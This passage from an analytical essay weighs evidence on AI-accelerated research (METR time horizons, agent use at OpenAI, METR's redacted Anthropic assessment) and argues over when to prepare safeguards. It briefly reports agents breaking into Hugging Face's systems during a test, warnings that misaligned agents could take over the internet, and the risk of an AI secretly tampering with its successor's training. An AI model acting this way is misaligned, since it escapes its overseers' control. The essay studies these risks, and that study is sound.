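The middle revenue forecast for three years ahead is about the size of today's world economy, and the highest is about 25 times that size. If the slowdown continued instead, with the growth rate still falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter, not far above its present level.

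Combined figures for several companies can also mislead, because total growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth would have risen even if both had kept to those trends, because Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold when Anthropic starts with a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when it starts with half.

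Revenue is a better early indicator than GDP because it responds within months. But it measures what customers pay, and competition from freely downloadable models can hold prices well below the value of the work. It also leaves out models that AI companies keep for themselves.

### Longer tasks

The best-known direct measure of AI's progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This time is a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person.

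A model's results on tasks of similar length vary more than the curve suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range from under 3 hours to over 12. The estimated pace of growth depends on the starting date. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

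Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks. When METR added new tasks and corrected old ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems were largely the same. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

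That can explain some of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models moved through this easy range, but it can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in early 2025. The increase from that to the horizon of Opus 4.5, released nine months later, implies a doubling time of just under four months, though this estimate is rough because both horizons are uncertain.

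The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that a plausible systematic error in these times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time is 131 days, an error that large shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time itself.

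METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and much weaker results on work that needed judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its researchers found none of them useful.

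Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models by letting them try many times and rewarding the successes. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. But a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into another computer succeeded, so the limits of this training method are more reassuring about automated management or science than about cyberattacks.

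### What agents achieve inside OpenAI

Results from real work show shorter time horizons than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers give to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the share that agents finished without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
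|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But researchers also changed what they delegated, and some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well.

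AI agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model. A research project needs both, so a low success rate on one can delay the whole project.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks results like these undermine the most alarming forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's horizons. His comparison implies that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The benchmark-based estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times as long. When he compared the same models, the benchmark-based estimate was still 33 times as long.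 He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam is right that a 26-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do 26 hours of an employee's work, and METR gives the same warning. The people METR times are new to each project and take longer than staff who know the code. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the overall quality of the work.

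The comparison may still exaggerate the gap, because researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete, such as making an unpromising idea work. Impossible tasks strongly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. The 50% figures are less sensitive to this problem, and they suggest a horizon of roughly two to four hours for real research work at OpenAI. This is far below the benchmark estimates, but long enough to change how a laboratory works.

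In October, the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. Respondents still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Researchers OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards.

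### Has AI made Anthropic's research faster?

A company can use many agents without making faster progress. The most direct evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

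METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks and includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the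 benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. On its main estimate, that would mean AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR could not test its assessment experimentally, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI assistance to compare with the first.

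According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it might help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. There is still reason to take the overall finding seriously, because METR was free to disclose the gaps and had expected less acceleration than it found, but the exact size of the acceleration deserves much less confidence.

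METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the public had received a less worrying picture than the company's own data supported. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had produced a significant speed-up but had not yet reached a factor of two. This was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

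Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. If that trend continues, Claude will lead most of the work by mid-2027. Like the revenue forecasts, this extrapolation could be badly wrong, because the easiest work is usually handed over first. Anthropic also based its estimates partly on Claude's own ratings.

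### Why GDP would hardly show it

Speeding up research at an AI laboratory adds almost nothing directly to GDP. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, based on the prices customers pay. If 2,000 researchers used that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or less than 0.004% of US GDP. This use would not appear as sales, because the company would be using its own product.

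National accounts usually value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If the same staff and computers make twice as many discoveries, the measured value stays the same. The gain reaches GDP only later, when customers buy better products and learn to use them.

Spending on computing is visible, as the data-centre boom shows, but investment figures don't show how much of the computing goes to research or how much progress it produces. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The steady acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

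### What could slow the acceleration

AI mostly speeds up researchers' own work, which is only one of the things progress depends on. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large the effect on researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Because effective compute multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, the growth rates of the two add:

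growth in effective compute = growth in algorithms + growth in training compute.

Suppose computing and algorithms each contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute 3 units, triple their old amount, to double the total to 4. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

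Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment computing).

If computing power stays the same, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and estimates that the researchers are sped up perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. This agreement is weak support for Cotra's estimate, because METR's May review of an earlier risk report had found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited earlier research showing that people judge such effects poorly.

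In the same model, a shortage of computing limits how much AI can speed up progress. If AI made researchers a hundred times faster but they had no more computing for experiments, algorithmic progress would be ten times as fast. Including training compute, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast as before, which is still extremely fast.

Experiments could also impose a much harder limit. A large training run takes weeks or months, and researchers can't find out how the model turns out any sooner by thinking faster. If half of a research project's time were spent waiting for results that nobody could speed up, perfect AI researchers would only double its speed. Anthropic's twofold acceleration might then be close to the maximum. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

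Poorly specified tasks are also likely to slow progress. An agent can make code run faster because it can measure the speed, but it has no such score for deciding which question is worth a month of computing. Researchers may also have to spend more time checking results. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. AI research has fewer formal proofs, so mistakes could go unnoticed for longer and waste expensive experiments.

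Diminishing returns could make an acceleration temporary. If each improvement in algorithms takes more work to find than the last, making researchers ten times as productive may double the pace of progress this year but raise it by less next year. AI would have to keep making researchers faster just to maintain the new pace. Progress will keep accelerating only if each generation of models improves research by more than the next set of discoveries requires, and one year of data is not enough to tell whether it does.

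### How much time and warning remain

Suppose dangerous capability were ten years away at the pace of 2024 and early 2025. If progress continued at the new pace, 1.9 times as fast, it would arrive in just over five years, or in about seven if the true figure were 1.4. If the pace doubled for one year and then returned to the old pace, it would take nine years. If the pace were twice the old one this year, four times next year and eight times the year after, it would take two and a half years. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the factors slowing progress won't get stronger.

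Nobody knows whether the starting distance is ten years, and an index of well-specified tasks may not track the abilities that matter most for a catastrophe. But the evidence makes it hard to argue that progress will be slow. Even the most reassuring estimate, 1.1, implies progress at least as fast as in the period when AI went from struggling with one-hour software tasks to completing some that take most of a day.

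This year's evidence also weakens the hope of ample warning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR did give some warning, publishing its finding while it still judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. But the finding required eleven weeks of unusual access to a company that could have refused it, and the warning came about a year after the acceleration began.

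## When should preparation begin?

Even if dangerous AI is still some years away, putting off preparation to work on more immediate problems could leave too little time, because most safeguards also take years to become effective. Legislators have to write and pass laws, regulators have to hire people who understand the technology, and hospitals and power companies have to replace vulnerable equipment.

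### Lead time

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous in 2034, a safeguard takes four years to build, and clear economic effects appear one year before the danger. People who wait for those effects start work in 2033 and finish in 2037, three years too late. To finish on time, they would have had to start in 2030, when the economic statistics still looked ordinary.

If L is the lead time and w is the length of the warning, both in years, the safeguard is late by

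L − w

whenever L is greater than w. The date of the danger does not appear in this formula. People who wait for the same sign will be three years late whether AI becomes dangerous in 2034 or in 2060, so a distant danger doesn't make economic effects a safer sign to wait for.

One year of warning is a realistic assumption. In the weak-link model in which AI's output tripled every year, growth passed 5% only a year before AI matched people. Four years is also realistic for a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its obligations starting later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

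An emergency programme that halved the four-year lead time would still finish a year late. Doing the general work early would help more. Suppose three of the four years go on things that almost any safeguard would need, such as training inspectors, building secure test facilities and giving a regulator legal powers. If people do that work now, they can leave the last year's work until the warning comes and still finish on time, with a safeguard that suits the AI that exists by then.

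### When nobody knows the date

Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years and a 90% chance that it takes twenty. A safeguard that takes four years to develop will be ready in either case if work starts today. If governments wait three years to start, it will be ready in year seven, which is two years too late if dangerous AI arrives in five years and thirteen years early if it takes twenty.

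Let p be the chance of early danger, B the expected harm that a safeguard prevents by being ready in time, and W the loss from having started too soon. Starting now is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × W.

If having the safeguard in time would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by five percentage points, B is $500 billion.

| Loss from starting too soon | Chance of early danger that justifies starting now |
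|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 9% |
| $500 billion | 50% |

A 10% chance would justify a measure that risked wasting $50 billion, but not one that risked wasting $500 billion. A disaster that killed many millions of people would probably do far more than the $10 trillion of harm assumed here, so a smaller chance would be enough to justify each measure. However, preparing a safeguard early helps only if the safeguard works.

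The loss from preparing too early depends heavily on how easily governments can reverse their measures. A government that cancels a testing programme after a year loses a year's budget, but if it creates a licensing system that existing companies then lobby to keep, the loss may continue for decades. A modest chance that serious AI risk is near therefore justifies cheap, reversible measures, while expensive or permanent ones need better evidence.

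One preparation that takes few resources is to work out how a slowdown would operate before deciding whether to have one. In June, Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if developers of the most advanced AI were able to slow down or stop for a while, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Countries could develop ways to check one another's compliance even if they never end up using them.

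### The case for waiting

Safeguards designed too early may not fit the technology that arrives. The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by intended use, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying the dangers of AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes this has changed completely, and that even an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

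One argument for waiting is that later models will more closely resemble the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against having slowed down in 2023, but a much weaker one against other kinds of preparation. For example, inspectors who started training then would be useful now, even though the models have changed. People could also make the same argument every year, since next year's models will always be closer to the dangerous ones than this year's.

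Social effects are even harder to predict than the technology. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo forecast AI's abilities up to 2026 very accurately but, as he later conceded, mostly got the social effects wrong. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, while few expected flattering chatbots to contribute to "AI psychosis". A government that prepared only for the predicted harms would have missed one that was already hurting people. But preparing for future dangers does not always take effort away from present ones. Repairing software faster, for example, protects people from today's criminals as well as from more capable AI.

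Early rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plans for AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

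A fixed compliance cost would burden small developers most. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would earn enough to cover it in under three hours at its current rate of revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in annual sales could not pay it. Exempting small developers would remove that burden, but safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A rule that applied only above a certain level of dangerous ability would spare most small models without exempting the risky ones, though it would require a cheap way to tell which models are risky.

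Finally, delay can lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. But slowing the development of new models would not stop hospitals and firms from adopting existing ones, which they are far from fully using. Slower development would probably do the most harm in medical research, where the newest models may make the most difference.

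### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead from the failure of predictions that policymakers should aim for *resilience*, which means adapting quickly to effects nobody foresaw rather than relying on forecasts or trying to prevent every harm. This could mean backup equipment for electricity grids, faster software repairs or larger stocks of protective masks. Such measures help against attackers who use any company's model, or no AI at all.

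They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, even the best hacker cannot remotely operate a valve that someone has to turn by hand.

Alongside resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce uncertainty by measuring the present better. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They accept that crossing those thresholds would make their theory much harder to defend, because only barriers outside the technology could then slow its effects. This makes their position easier to test than a general claim that AI is overhyped.

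Relying on resilience doesn't justify delay, because replacing old equipment in thousands of hospitals and water systems also takes years. Resilience also works less well against some dangers than others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were taking part in a test. If a test counts as deployment, outsiders need to see what happens inside AI companies long before a product goes on sale.

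Amodei thinks a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He warned in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Stronger defences at companies like Hugging Face would reduce that danger, but they would do little about an AI that secretly tampered with its successor's training.

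People on both sides could still agree on a good deal of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. In 2025 they were working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of that team supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. All three would reduce uncertainty, so Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to accept them too. Lifland, in turn, has no obvious reason to oppose better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

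Agreement would probably not extend to limiting the pace of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They also warn that even the relatively easy measures will be very hard to put into practice.

### Which signs should prompt action?

Governments could decide in advance which evidence would make them act, but every kind of evidence has drawbacks.

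| Evidence | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Economic indicators | Public, and hard for one company to manipulate | May change only after AI is dangerous |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Closest to the danger itself | Models can go from failure to success very quickly |
| Faster AI research | Indicates how soon the other evidence could change | Depends on companies' private data |
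| Expert forecasts | Can come years in advance | No record of accuracy on catastrophes |

Economic indicators suit gradual disempowerment but not cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or loss of control inside a laboratory, none of which requires wide adoption.

Tests of dangerous AI abilities give little notice unless governments act on fairly easy ones. A model first beat the British AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network in April, and in September OpenAI released a model that could beat the institute's hardest network. A government that acted on the April result would have had about five months' notice, but one that waited for success on the hardest network would have had none, because OpenAI's models went straight from never succeeding there to succeeding reliably.

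A speedup in research can be an earlier sign of change than outside tests or economic data, but METR could measure the speedup at Anthropic only because the company gave it unusual access.

Forecasts can come much earlier, but nobody knows how accurate they are. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a precise-looking probability of extinction implies expertise that nobody has, because no one has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one. This objection is right, and it applies equally to anyone who confidently puts the chance at 0.1%. Governments can allow for this uncertainty by asking whether a measure would still be worthwhile if the forecast were ten times too high. The measure that risked $1 billion in the earlier example passes this test easily, since it needs only a 0.2% chance of early danger to be worthwhile.

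Anthropic has already acted on a forecast. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

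Acting on expectations gave Anthropic more time than waiting for proof would have. It also made a false alarm more likely, which is acceptable if the resulting precautions are easy to reverse. The larger weakness is that Anthropic makes the forecast itself. A less cautious company with the same policy could make a lower forecast and continue without the precautions. An independent evaluator could make the forecast instead, but it would need the kind of access METR had.

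### Why people who think today's risk is low still disagree

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from existing models low, as Anthropic and METR do. But he wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

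A low risk rating today is consistent with an alarming forecast for the decade. For example, if the risk is 0.1% this year and grows by half every year, it adds up to about 11% over ten years, with more than two-thirds of that in the last three. These figures are illustrative and are not Hubinger's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without pausing it. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version and has already delayed training its next model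 by six weeks.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would achieve fairly little. In his team's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in training would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But even if the actual delays were several times longer, they would make up only a fraction of the three years missing in the lead-time example.

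Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. They disagree largely about lead time, and neither position depends on AI having already changed the economy.

Sacks sees much less urgency. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he has said that worried laboratories can slow down on their own, and that product liability should discipline them rather than a system of approvals. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Liability gives a company a strong incentive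 to prevent harms it could afford to pay for, but no company could pay for a catastrophe costing many trillions of dollars. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The charge of regulatory capture is about who would gain from the rules, and it could be correct even if the danger were close. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Anthropic and points out that it is winning the race it wants to slow. But he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

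OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested another approach on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. A safeguard that took four years to build would then delay the next advance instead of arriving three years late. But the companies would have to reach the agreement, and find a way to enforce it, before AI reached the first limit.

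They would also need a reliable way to measure intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A score of 4 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still train it, by trial and error, to break into computer networks.
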